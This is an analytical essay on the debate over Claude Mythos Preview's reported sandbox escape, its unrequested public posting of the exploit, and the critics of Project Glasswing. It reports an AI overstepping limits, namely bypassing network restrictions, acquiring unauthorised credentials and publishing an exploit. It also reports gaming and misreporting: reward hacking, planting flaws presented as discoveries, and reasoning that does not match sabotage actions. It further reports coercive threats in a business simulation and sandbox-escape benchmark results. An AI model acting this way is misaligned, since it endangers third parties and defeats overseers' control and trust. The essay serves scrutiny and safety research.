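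### Checking the essay against the card

The AI Commons wrote that Mythos Preview "is not a chatbot" and that Anthropic described it as a "vulnerability‑finding machine", but gave no source for the second quotation. In the card, Anthropic described a general model with great strengths in research and engineering as well as hacking, and wrote that its staff had come to use it "quite broadly".

The model also chats, sometimes at length about philosophy. *Why was Claude Mythos thinking about Mark Fisher?* (González Senosiain, 2026) discusses a passage in the card about the model's habit of bringing up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in unrelated conversations. When asked for more, it would give answers such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher". This habit suggests that the model was not built only to find security holes.

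This mistake makes the escape look more routine than it was. If Anthropic had built a hacking tool, the escape would only have shown that the tool worked. But Anthropic built a general assistant, which has the same hacking skill available while it does the ordinary jobs people give it.

The essay also describes everything as happening "inside a controlled experiment designed to let it happen", but the model left its posts on real public websites, where the testers had no control over who read them. The testers did invite the attempt, and the group was right that this was not a break-in at a working business.

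The AI Commons essay gives two versions of the testers' instruction. In the opening summary, they told the model to try to get out and report back if it succeeded, which is close to Anthropic's account. Later, the essay adds an instruction to demonstrate success, which Anthropic never reported, and puts "unprompted" in quotation marks. The group's argument needs the extra instruction to explain the posts, the only part of the story it can't otherwise explain.

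The essay quotes the email, without a source, as "I'm out" and calls it "a performance" because the model was following a prompt. The group was right that a requested message isn't evidence of gloating. But a performance can be sincere, at least among people. González Senosiain cites the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who concluded in 1921 that the crying and singing at Australian funerals were both obligatory and compatible with real feeling. González Senosiain applies this to the model's remarks about Fisher and argues that their conventional phrasing doesn't prove that they were empty or that anybody was there to mean them. Similarly, the user's request explains why the model sent the email but leaves open what, if anything, went on inside the model as it did so.

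The AI Commons ended its essay by urging readers to ask who was in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had named the founding members on launch day, and the essay itself mentions three of them. Anthropic had not named the other organisations, so the question was fair in their case.

### The argument from the sandwich

The most original part of the essay is about lunch. The AI Commons credited David Graeber, an anthropologist known for his books on bureaucracy and pointless jobs, with teaching people to notice small, absurd details because they reveal the gap between a story and what happened, but it didn't say where he taught this. The EAARTHNET team's March post had used the same phrase, "Graeber taught us", to introduce a different lesson, that absurd systems survive because people forget they can refuse. Both pieces rely more on Graeber's name than on any particular idea of his.

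The method itself is reasonable, since a dull detail can deflate an exciting story. The researcher was eating a sandwich in a park, and from this detail The AI Commons inferred that the incident was not a high-stakes breach but a controlled test run by somebody who "felt comfortable enough to take lunch outdoors".

Anthropic wrote that the email was "unexpected" and that the researcher learned of the escape from it. The researcher had therefore gone to the park before knowing that the model had escaped, so being relaxed there is not evidence of how serious the escape was.

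A defender of the essay could make the weaker claim that the researcher went out while the test was running, or at least before knowing its result, and presumably wouldn't have done so if colleagues had thought the test was dangerous. That is probably true and is some evidence of what people at Anthropic expected.

Anthropic has since admitted that its expectations were wrong, which weakens the argument. Later in the card, the company wrote that it was "not aware of the level of risk" these early versions posed when it first used them internally. During training, it had noticed some loosely similar reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a loophole without doing the task properly, but it couldn't tell how that would carry over to real work. Its automated audits hadn't clearly shown how serious the problem could be either. The company called this kind of surprise "a concerning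 precedent".

This admission covered a whole list of incidents, not only the email test, and Anthropic judged the risk "ultimately manageable". In tests that separated the model's inclinations from its skill, every version Anthropic had used looked less risky than recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The admission makes an employee's relaxed manner poor evidence that the stakes were low that day, though it doesn't prove that they were high.

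The AI Commons could have made a much better argument from the same page of the card. In the footnote just before the one about the sandwich, Anthropic pointed out that the model had not shown it could reach its own weights or any internal systems. That is a reason to think the escape was less serious than a prison break, regardless of where the researcher was at the time.

People also used the lunch in the park to frighten their audience. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* opens its account of the test with that scene, then explains that the model wasn't supposed to have internet access. According to González Senosiain, the writer Isaac Marcet was still using the scene in the Spanish newspaper *El País* on 29 September, almost six months after the launch. In Marcet's version, the AI had got out of Anthropic's lab and was "finally free, like an eel, on the internet".

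González Senosiain made several of the same objections to Marcet that The AI Commons had made to its unnamed post. He pointed out that a simulated user had requested the escape and that the sandwich comes from a footnote. But he reported that the model had published its exploit without being asked, and didn't try to explain that away. He also made a more careful criticism than calling the story a scam. He worried that when people retell these stories, behaviour from a technical document becomes "somebody's desire".

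### The *Financial Times* and its publicist

The *Financial Times* mocked the episode through Rutherford Hall, a fictional publicist whose "recovered messages" it pretends to print. Hall had already appeared in the newspaper in December 2025, when *We need a plan to leverage my success* promised a behind-the-scenes look at the "critical communications strategist".

In a column summarised by AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, Hall advises Anthropic on how to talk about safety problems. A prototype called Claude Mythos has "escaped" a "sandbox", and Hall worries about how that will sound. To people outside the field, phrases like "escaped" and "circumventing safeguards" suggest *Jurassic Park*, with something dangerous testing the fences.

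The joke depends on the word "escape", which security testers use routinely without picturing a dinosaur, but which most newspaper readers know only from films. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic put its most reassuring point in a footnote, and Hall would presumably have opened with it.

According to AI Directory, Hall also stresses that the system stayed in a controlled environment and never reached the open web. That contradicts the card, in which Anthropic reported that the model gained broad internet access. A publicist might well distort the facts this way, so the line could be part of the joke. AI Directory took it literally and concluded that AI companies can scare the public "even when nothing escaped into the wider internet". Its summary makes the test sound milder than Anthropic's own account does.

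The column's accusation also differs from the one in *The Anthropic scam?*. The AI Commons thought Anthropic had frightened people on purpose because fear was good for business. The column portrays an Anthropic that needs Hall because it has frightened people by accident, through clumsy wording, and wants to stop.

In a second column, Hall's client is the model itself. According to AI Directory, Claude Mythos contacts him on WhatsApp for help with its "image problems". Hall asks what he would ask any new client, including who will pay. He also asks whether Anthropic knows about the conversation, how the model got into a private staff group, and whether it is blocking messages to the company. The model wants to give interviews, but Hall advises against it. He also warns that claiming access to payment systems and bank accounts could badly damage public trust.

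The humour here comes from treating an alarming machine as a difficult celebrity. Hall notices every sign that the model is out of control but treats each one as a public relations problem. The invented model is quite close to the one in the headlines about bragging, but nothing like the one in the card, which sent a message because a user had told it to.

At least one AI-written news digest treated the satire as real news. One of Google's small Gemini models wrote Pulse Augur's *Crisis manager Rutherford Hall represents AI model client in unprecedented PR challenge* from a social media post about the satire. The digest described Hall as a crisis management firm that was "reportedly preparing" to represent an AI model, and cited the *Financial Times* as a credible source.

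### Shorter jokes

In return2ozma's Lemmy thread, one user joked that the testers "literally asked it to break out" and were then terribly shocked when it did. The joke works well as a response to the thread's headline, which didn't mention that the testers had told the model to break out.

It works less well against the card. Anthropic did admit to being surprised, but by how dangerous the early versions' behaviour could be in general. It presented the escape itself as evidence of ability. Another user gave more or less this answer: the test was meant to find out whether the model could escape, and the result was important because earlier models had failed. (Anthropic's account of the test doesn't compare the model with earlier ones, so that last part was the user's own addition.)

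The same defender then confused two separate stories, in a way that would have helped the other side. An article quoted in the thread mentioned Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who had asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and woken up to a working exploit. The defender thought these engineers had run the escape test, and suggested that their inexperience might explain the holes in the sandbox. In a third comment, somebody admitted to having confused the test with reports of models that ignored their instructions, an easy mistake because the card lists several such incidents right after the email test.

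A user on X dismissed launch stories like this one as "capeshit", a rude slang word for superhero films, which tend to follow a formula where each new threat has to be bigger than the last. The complaint about tone fits the prison-break versions of the story better than Anthropic's own paragraph, which is fairly dry apart from the detail about the sandwich. It also doesn't dispute the facts.

Other jokes targeted the whole company or industry. The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* recalls a writer's suggestion that the company had earned a Nobel Prize in marketing. The joke is that the warnings are effective advertising.

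In September, *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (Doctorow, 2026) offered a nearly opposite explanation, in which the fear is ridiculous but sincere and the people telling the frightening stories believe them most. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, wasn't writing about the April email. He joked that the staff of AI companies lock themselves in the bathroom, hold torches under their chins and moan "AI" until they wet themselves in terror. He thought this explained how a company could hire a large sales team while panicking that its product might end humanity.

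## Did the model only do what it was told?

Behind the jokes about testers who ask a model to break out and then act shocked is a serious argument. It is the best one the critics have, because Anthropic's own account supports its factual premises:

1. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from the sandbox and message the researcher.
2. The model escaped and messaged the researcher.
3. An agent that does what somebody asks is obeying, not rebelling.

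Neither the escape nor the email is evidence that the model wanted to get out. The test also isn't evidence that it didn't want to, since a model that wanted to get out would presumably have accepted the same instruction.

The instruction to escape explains why the model tried, but not why the attempt worked. If a bank hires someone to try to get into its vault and he succeeds, the bank learns that it needs a better vault, even though it learns nothing about his honesty. Critics tend to conclude from the instruction that nothing worrying happened. The AI Commons wrote that the panic was "not proportional to the event", partly because the model had been following its instructions.

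In its risk assessment, Anthropic separately estimated the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would succeed, since harm requires both. The requested escape is evidence about the chance of success. It would matter even if the model had no goals of its own, because a criminal could give it the same instruction. In that sense, "it only did what it was told" describes Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the model, which was the danger that people would tell it to break into things.

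Models also differ in how readily they obey this kind of instruction. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 18 escape tasks from the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused four of the tasks outright. About 46% of its attempts included some language of refusal, typically where it questioned whether it had authorisation. The older Claude models in the same tests hardly ever refused. So the instruction doesn't fully explain why a model attempts an escape, because another model might have asked for permission first.

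### Why testers ask for an escape

Asking a model to escape tests directly what it can do when it tries hard. Waiting for it to try on its own would be slower and would not answer that question. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw unrequested attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, so a tester who gave no instruction might sit through thousands of sessions to see a handful of attempts.

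Asking also tests the sandbox. If a model stays inside because it had no reason to leave, the testers have learned very little about the walls. If it tries as hard as it can and fails, they have some reason to trust the sandbox whatever the model may want later. (The exception is a model that deliberately underperforms, which Anthropic acknowledged as a gap in its own sandbox checks.)

UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains how testers can do this fairly safely by putting one sandbox inside another. The institute places the sandbox under test inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own defences. The testers tell the model that it is in a sandbox and that its goal is to get out, but not which weakness they have left for it. It succeeds if it escapes the inner sandbox and reads a secret piece of text stored in the virtual machine, which still isolates it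 from the testers' real machines.

This design protects the institute's computers, but would not by itself have prevented Anthropic's embarrassment. Marchand and colleagues gave their agents internet access from the start, because they were measuring whether a model could get out of the sandbox and into the machine running it. In the email test, the barrier was the network restriction, and once the model got past it, nothing stopped it from posting on public websites.

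Even experts who build escape tests leave gaps. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their tasks, the models found four ways out that the team had not intended. The team closed each one and checked the records of successful escapes for more.

### How good was the sandbox?

The escape is hard to judge without knowing how secure the sandbox was, and Anthropic disclosed very little about that. It called the exploit "moderately sophisticated" and said it had several steps, so the model did have to get around some restrictions. But the company later cited the incident as a reason to think its sandboxes might sometimes be misconfigured, which suggests that someone at Anthropic had set this one up incorrectly.

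Anthropic also didn't say whether the simulated user gave the model any hints. When Marchand and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 which type of weakness to look for, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled. There is no sign that the investigator model did anything similar in the email test, but nobody outside the company can rule it out without seeing the instruction.

The best available comparison is the hacking tests mentioned earlier, which outside partners ran on an early version of the model and Anthropic summarised in section 3.4 of the card. The model was good at exploiting known flaws and misconfigurations but could not get out of a sound, up-to-date sandbox. It also completed an attack on a simulated company network, which the partners thought would take an expert more than ten hours, but could not complete one on a simulated industrial control system.

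The sandbox in the email test was probably misconfigured. If so, the escape is another example of the model defeating a flawed sandbox. It shows that the model could find a weakness in a real company's set-up and turn it into a working multi-step exploit, but not that it could have escaped a well-built sandbox.

This is not very reassuring, because misconfigured sandboxes are common. UK AISI notes that the mistakes in its easier tasks readily occur in developers' tools and quickly built prototypes. Anthropic reported four later incidents in which a configuration mistake connected Claude models to the open internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

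The failure against the well-configured sandbox may also understate what the model can do. Anthropic called the partners' results a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The partners also tested an early version. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and the version that Glasswing participants received in April was much stronger. The partners' results are therefore a poor guide to the final model's limits. They are probably a better guide to the email test, which also involved an early version, though Anthropic did not say whether it was the same one.

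In a later test outside Anthropic, Mythos Preview solved every task set by Marchand and colleagues at least once in five tries. When they first ran the tasks, the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about half of their attempts and never on the two hardest levels. They had to update their paper within two months of publication because of the Mythos Preview result.

Some of that jump came from a bigger budget. The researchers let the newer models process 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times as many as the original group. It is fairer to compare Mythos Preview with other models that had the same allowance. Each made about 90 attempts, five at each of the 18 tasks:

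| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview failed about half as often as the other models. Each time it failed, it had crashed the sandbox while trying to break out and could not continue. Marchand and colleagues counted crashes as failures because in real life a crash would attract attention and end the attempt. But counting them this way probably makes the model look slightly less skilled than it is.

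But the researchers deliberately built a weakness that security specialists already knew about into each of the 18 tasks. The results strengthen the finding that Mythos Preview is very good at escaping from flawed sandboxes, including ones with quite difficult flaws. They don't show whether it can find a new way out of a sound one. The institute also keeps a private set of tasks, but the published scores are for the public set.

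Anthropic does not seem to have regarded the email test as a fluke. For its most autonomous internal work, it relied on either a sandbox or an automatic filter that blocks risky actions. In the risk update, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these, since it had already got past earlier versions of them to do harmless things.

### The posting that nobody requested

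The argument that the model only followed instructions does not cover the public posts, because by Anthropic's account nobody asked for them. The AI Incident Database limited Incident 1613 to these posts, and its editors asked that any further reports under that number deal only with the disclosure of the exploit. They created the entry on 30 July, almost four months after Anthropic published the card. It lists Anthropic as both the system's developer and one of the parties allegedly harmed.

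This is a sensible way to divide the episode, because someone can accept everything the critics say about the instruction and still think something went wrong. The editors also linked the entry to a similar one from September 2026, about OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances.

The AI Commons defended the posts by citing an instruction to demonstrate success, but Anthropic never reported such an instruction. Even without it, a defender could argue that the user obviously wanted to know whether the escape had worked, and that a page on the public internet is good proof. Security researchers often publish accounts of their exploits, so a model trained on a great deal of their writing might publish its own as the normal way to finish the job.

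This plausibly explains why the model did it, but works less well as an excuse. Security researchers normally give a system's owner time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic followed that practice itself. Rob Wiblin noted in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* that the company had given details of only about 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, because the rest still needed fixing. The email was enough to prove that the model had got out, and it went only to the person who needed to know. The posts added little proof and made the method available to strangers.

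Saying that the posts were in the spirit of the task also assumes that an instruction to achieve something permits any method that seems to help. In one case Anthropic described, the company Andon Labs had an early version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending machine business against other models, and told it that only the most profitable would avoid being shut down. The model made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut them off unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that the supplier had not billed it for. The instruction to beat the competition arguably covered the threat, but it is harder to argue that it covered keeping the delivery, and harder still to argue that "send a message to the researcher" covered publishing an exploit.

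Trying to demonstrate success is not always harmless, either. When users asked early versions of the model to find security flaws in a program, it occasionally inserted flaws itself and then presented them as discoveries. Anthropic saw this only inside sandboxes, never in real software, and classed it among clearly dishonest behaviours that appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses. The posts were not dishonest in this way, because the model really had escaped. But in both cases it seems to have prioritised showing a result over what the user would have accepted.

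Still, the posting shows that an early version would sometimes publish things without permission, but a single session is almost no evidence of how often.

### The alarmed readings

Some people who knew about the instruction were alarmed anyway. Wiblin, who recorded *How scary is Claude Mythos?* for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours two days after the launch, found the posting more worrying than the escape.

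His boldest claim was that Mythos Preview, if given the tools that make it useful, such as some network access and the ability to run code, could probably break out of "whatever software box we try to put it ...". He reasoned that any such box is itself software, that software contains unknown flaws, and that this model is extremely good at finding them.

Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion did not hold in the card's one direct test, where the model failed to find a new exploit in the well-configured sandbox. One likely reason is that breaking out is harder than finding flaws in general. Someone hunting for flaws can try thousands of programs and report the ones that break, while a model in a sandbox has to break the particular software around it before it runs out of time. Wiblin could still be right about the final version, or about a model with a larger budget, but neither the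 email test nor anything else had shown it at the time.

*How scary is Claude Mythos?* is stronger on propensity. Because the model was told to escape, its escape is not evidence that it wanted to. But the instruction doesn't show that the model has no such wish, and that claim rests on Anthropic's other tests. Wiblin gave several reasons for caution about those tests. One was a technical error that let the software scoring the model during training read its private reasoning in about 8% of episodes. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its private reasoning, it may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still having them. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had affected the final model.

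Wiblin also cited an experiment in which outside testers wrote the beginning of an attempt to sabotage AI safety research, then checked whether the model would carry on. An early version of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview carried on, its written reasoning didn't match its actions 65% of the time. It didn't sabotage anything when the testers hadn't started the sabotage for it. So this experiment has the same limitation as the requested escape, since it shows only what the model would do after people had set it going. Wiblin said he would bet on the boring explanation, but he still called the finding worrying and said it deserved further investigation.

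On 29 April, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a more policy-focused warning, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In it, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) wrote that the model had "escaped a constrained environment" and then publicised its success. They offered this as an example of "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions" but did not mention that a user had requested the escape, an omission to which a critic would be right to object.

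The objection does little to weaken the article, though, because the rest of its case doesn't depend on its sentence about the sandbox escape. The article ends with a table that matches behaviour in the card to the institute's warning signs for loss of control. The table leaves out the escape but includes the model's private suspicion that it was being tested, its attempts to cover its tracks, its searches for credentials, and its habit of shutting down more jobs than it was asked to.

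Verma and Tkeshelashvili also give the best answer to the claim that obedience is not rebellion. They argue that people can lose control of a model even if it never rebels. They ask what a very capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some freedom, and "imperfectly enforced constraints". It might pursue only the goal it was given and treat the rules as obstacles. It would then be obedient in the critics' sense but could still do a lot of damage. Because short tests before release are bad at catching this, Verma and Tkeshelashvili want governments and companies to rely more on staged releases and on monitoring models in use.

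### Ten thousand escapes?

The card contains much better evidence on that question than the email test. Anthropic looked for bad habits in several hundred thousand records sampled from the model's training, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and scored the records, and researchers read the summaries and some of the records.

They found that the model occasionally bypassed network restrictions, without being asked to, and downloaded data from the internet that let it take a shortcut through its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. More often, in about 0.2% of episodes, it gave itself more access inside its practice environment after being blocked. Telling it not to do things like this did not always help.

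Anthropic said that the model also reached the internet without being asked, using the same method as in the requested escape. This weakens the claim that the model in the email story was only following orders. In every case Anthropic saw, though, the model used its internet access only to complete its task by cheating, which is not evidence of a wish for freedom.

One blogger later argued that the sandwich had distracted everybody from this passage, and that percentages made the behaviour sound rarer than it was. Working from public data, the blogger estimated that Mythos Preview had gone through at least 100 million training episodes. The sum is then simple:

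100,000,000 episodes × 0.0001 = 10,000 successful escapes to the internet

By the same reasoning, there would have been about 50,000 attempts, and 200,000 episodes in which the model gave itself extra access.

These totals are rough. Anthropic has not published the number of episodes, and the outside estimate is only meant to be right to the nearest power of ten. Anthropic's percentages come from a sample. If the company looked at 300,000 records, for example, a rate of 0.01% would mean it found about 30 successful escapes. The true total could easily be several times higher or lower than 10,000. Even a total of 1,000 escapes that nobody asked for seems a more important fact about the model than one requested email.

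The blogger also suspected that training had rewarded many of these escapes and so made the model better at hacking, although Anthropic had said it did not explicitly train for that skill. The risk update lends some support to the claim that training rewarded escapes. Anthropic admitted in the update that its checks had failed to catch some faulty practice environments before the model trained in them, and cited this same behaviour as evidence.

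The second half is more doubtful, and the blogger claimed only about 70% confidence in the theory as a whole. Ten thousand escapes could involve far fewer methods. Anthropic wrote of "the technique", which suggests that the model may have used one method repeatedly, and it would have learned little from the later repetitions. Other readers wondered why the behaviour stayed so rare if training had rewarded it. The overall average doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell during training. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the rate for each stage.

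The blogger originally described this as the model "hacking Anthropic". A commenter who appears to be a researcher at the company called the phrase misleading, because most people would take it to mean that the model had run something on Anthropic's own systems outside the sandboxes. As far as the commenter knew, it had not. The model had reached the internet from sandboxes that were supposed to restrict it, and had gained permissions within them that it was not meant to have. The commenter was willing to call this behaviour "reward hacking", and perhaps even "hacking".

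The blogger conceded the point about ordinary usage and changed the title to refer to Anthropic's sandboxes. But the blogger replied that the company or its suppliers had built those sandboxes specifically to contain the model, and worried that people who work at AI companies choose words that make this behaviour sound tamer than it is. Another reader argued that a sandbox consists largely of the permissions it enforces, so a model that gives itself forbidden permissions has broken the sandbox even if it never gets out.

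The commenter was right about the wording, and Anthropic made the same distinction about the email test. But the distinction applies only to training and to that test. "Hacking Anthropic" would be a much fairer description of what early versions did in ordinary work, where they obtained credentials they were not meant to have. Anthropic reported that some of these were for its source code storage and its own model-access service.

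## Was the story told to sell the model?

The suspicion behind the jokes is reasonable, because Anthropic hoped to sell models like Mythos Preview eventually and a frightening story can make a product look powerful. But the critics mixed three accusations that need different evidence: that Anthropic made the story up, that it told a true story to impress people, and that it used a true story to win support for a plan that gave a few large companies control of a valuable tool.

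Anthropic has not released the session log, the email or the web posts, which would settle whether the episode happened. But the critics have offered no evidence that it invented anything, and even the essay with "scam" in its title accepts that the test took place. The story is also plausible, because outside testers found the model very good at escaping from badly configured sandboxes. If Anthropic had invented the story as an advertisement, it would probably have left out its own apparent mistake in setting up the test computer.

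Anthropic's motive for telling the story is harder to establish. The best evidence would be internal drafts and messages, which no outsider has, but outsiders can compare the results Anthropic advertised with the ones it reported only deep in the card. To judge the accusation about control, they can look at who got access, on what terms, and whether the group grew.

### What Anthropic advertised

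Anthropic did not mention the test in its launch announcement for Project Glasswing, which would have been the obvious place to use the email story to sell the model. It based its case on flaws the model had found, including the old one in OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and several in Linux that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

This counts against The AI Commons's claim that Anthropic was using the successful escape to build Glasswing. The draft announcement that leaked in March also justified a restricted launch on security grounds, before the public had heard of any escape.

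Some evidence does suggest that the story was marketing. The sandwich detail has no technical purpose, Anthropic put the incident first in its list, and Sam Bowman told the story on X. Somebody at the company must have noticed that it was a good story. But people also make a warning vivid when they want others to remember it, so these choices don't show that the aim was to sell anything.

### The critics who passed over the email

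Three of the best-known sceptics, Gary Marcus, Cal Newport and Davi Ottenheimer, attacked Anthropic's claims about software flaws and didn't discuss the email.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, responded the day after the launch with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that the Firefox test ran without the browser's sandbox, that models anyone can download could do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified set-up, and that the new model was only incrementally better than recent ones. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote.

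Newport, a computer scientist and author, made a similar case in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He pointed out that Anthropic had already credited its previous model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known hacking benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid progress but no nightmare. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

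The benchmark gap is larger than it looks, because a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% means that the model failed about half as often.

Flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by the security writer Ottenheimer, examines the card's hacking chapter closely. His best point is about the Firefox test, where Mythos Preview took full control in 72.4% of its attempts, but in only 4.4% when Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws. Anthropic put the first figure in its launch blog and the second on page 52 of the card. This is good evidence that the company chose results for effect, though it concerns the exploits and not the email. Ottenheimer concentrated on pages 47 to 53, and the email story is on page 55.

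All three cited an experiment by the security start-up AISLE, in which eight small, cheap models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had shown off. A reader who commented on Newport's post pointed out that AISLE had given the models the faulty code directly, often with a hint, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in a very large program. The reader also noticed that Newport had counted this experiment twice, by crediting a separate one to the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who was just quoting AISLE. A commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cited a test by another firm, Semgrep, in which even leading models missed the flaws without hints.

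Even if these critics were right about everything, the email story could still be true and important. A model could get out of one badly configured sandbox without being able to find thousands of unknown flaws. The escape also doesn't show that Anthropic's count of flaws was accurate.

### How big was the jump?

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on 11 June and reached different conclusions about exploiting flaws and finding them.

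It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index of how well models exploit flaws. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better.

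Four tests accounted for much of the jump. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the evidence is less independent than it appears. The fourth was the AI Security Institute's pair of simulated network attacks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. ExploitBench leaves the usual defences switched on, which addresses part of the complaint about Firefox, but a model can get full marks without breaking out of the browser's sandbox.

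Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In June, such organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the pre-launch record, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). But companies were spending far more on looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money.

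The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantages at finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

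Firefox shows the opposite pattern. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* estimates that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, and about 65 a month in February and March, when it used Opus 4.6 with specially built search tools. In April, with Mythos Preview, it fixed 423. These figures suggest that both the tools and the new model made a large difference, though a rough comparison of months can't separate their effects from those of extra effort.

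The sceptics were partly right. Anthropic's most quoted claim was that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, but finding flaws is the skill in which its improvement is least certain. There is better evidence that it improved at exploiting flaws, which Cheng and colleagues said had worried them most.

### Moat, cartel or gatekeeper?

The AI Commons argued that Google, Apple, Nvidia and "a handful of other tech giants" would use the model to protect themselves and leave everyone else exposed. It first called Glasswing a "competitive moat", a business term for an advantage that keeps rivals out, and then a "cartel", which normally means competitors who agree to limit supply or fix prices.

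Ottenheimer made this argument more fully in his April essay on flyingpenguin. He wrote that by choosing who could use the model, Anthropic had made itself something like a government office that grants security clearances. But no law had given it that role, Congress did not oversee it, and the public could not request its records. Members could fix their own products first and might learn which competitors were exposed. Ottenheimer called this "regulatory capture dressed as restraint" and worried most about the precedent, since the next company to do it might have worse judgement.

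This argument doesn't fit well with his other one, because if cheap models that anyone can download find the same flaws, a company outside Glasswing hasn't lost much. Ottenheimer answered that the real benefit was membership itself, including a say over when flaws became public. That is possible, but membership is worth much less than exclusive control of a uniquely powerful tool, which is what The AI Commons feared.

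The membership doesn't fit the word "cartel" well. The publicly named launch partners included the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software. Ottenheimer listed it but still described the partners as coming entirely from the industry's largest incumbents. Another partner, Google, sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic also invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access.

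The roughly 150 organisations Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries and from fields such as power, water and healthcare. The company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need tools like this one. A company trying to keep a tool scarce would not normally widen access like this, though Anthropic still decided who got in. One reader told Ottenheimer that "cartel" went beyond the evidence. The reader considered Glasswing closer to a private gatekeeper that still deserved scrutiny, which seems the best description.

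Anthropic partly conceded the point at launch, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. According to a notice reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended its two newest models on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic therefore did not have final authority over the decision, but the government's involvement was not the open process that Ottenheimer wanted.

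### "Funny tokens"

Anthropic pledged Glasswing up to $100 million in credit for using the model, but only $4 million in cash, as donations. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* records that $2.5 million of the cash went to two open-source security projects through the foundation and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

Ottenheimer called the credits "funny tokens" and compared them to Monopoly money. He argued that Anthropic was paying its partners in its own product to test and endorse that product. The credits do resemble a free trial, since members would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6 after the credits ran out. But running a large model costs money, and an open-source project can use free access to fix real flaws. The credits could both help the partners and increase sales.

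### What Glasswing found

In April, six days after the launch, Ottenheimer complained that no partner had confirmed a specific finding. The complaint was fair at the time. Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, reporting that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, 400 of them at the internet company Cloudflare. Most of the flaws remained secret while the partners fixed them, so outsiders could not check the total.

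Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, fixed | 75 |

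In a June briefing for company boards, Ottenheimer (2026) wrote that Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 flaws and shown only 75 fixes. That comparison is misleading. The 23,019 were possible flaws of every severity, most of which nobody had yet checked or sent to a maintainer. The 75 fixes were for the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. About one in seven of those had been fixed, which is still low. Anthropic said this was because the reports were recent, fixes that maintainers made quietly were hard to count, and too few people were available to do the work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

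Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and found something "fishy" in the data. He was pleased that the programme was finding flaws but objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its numbers without the details. He also flatly denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, a stronger claim than Epoch AI's evidence supports.

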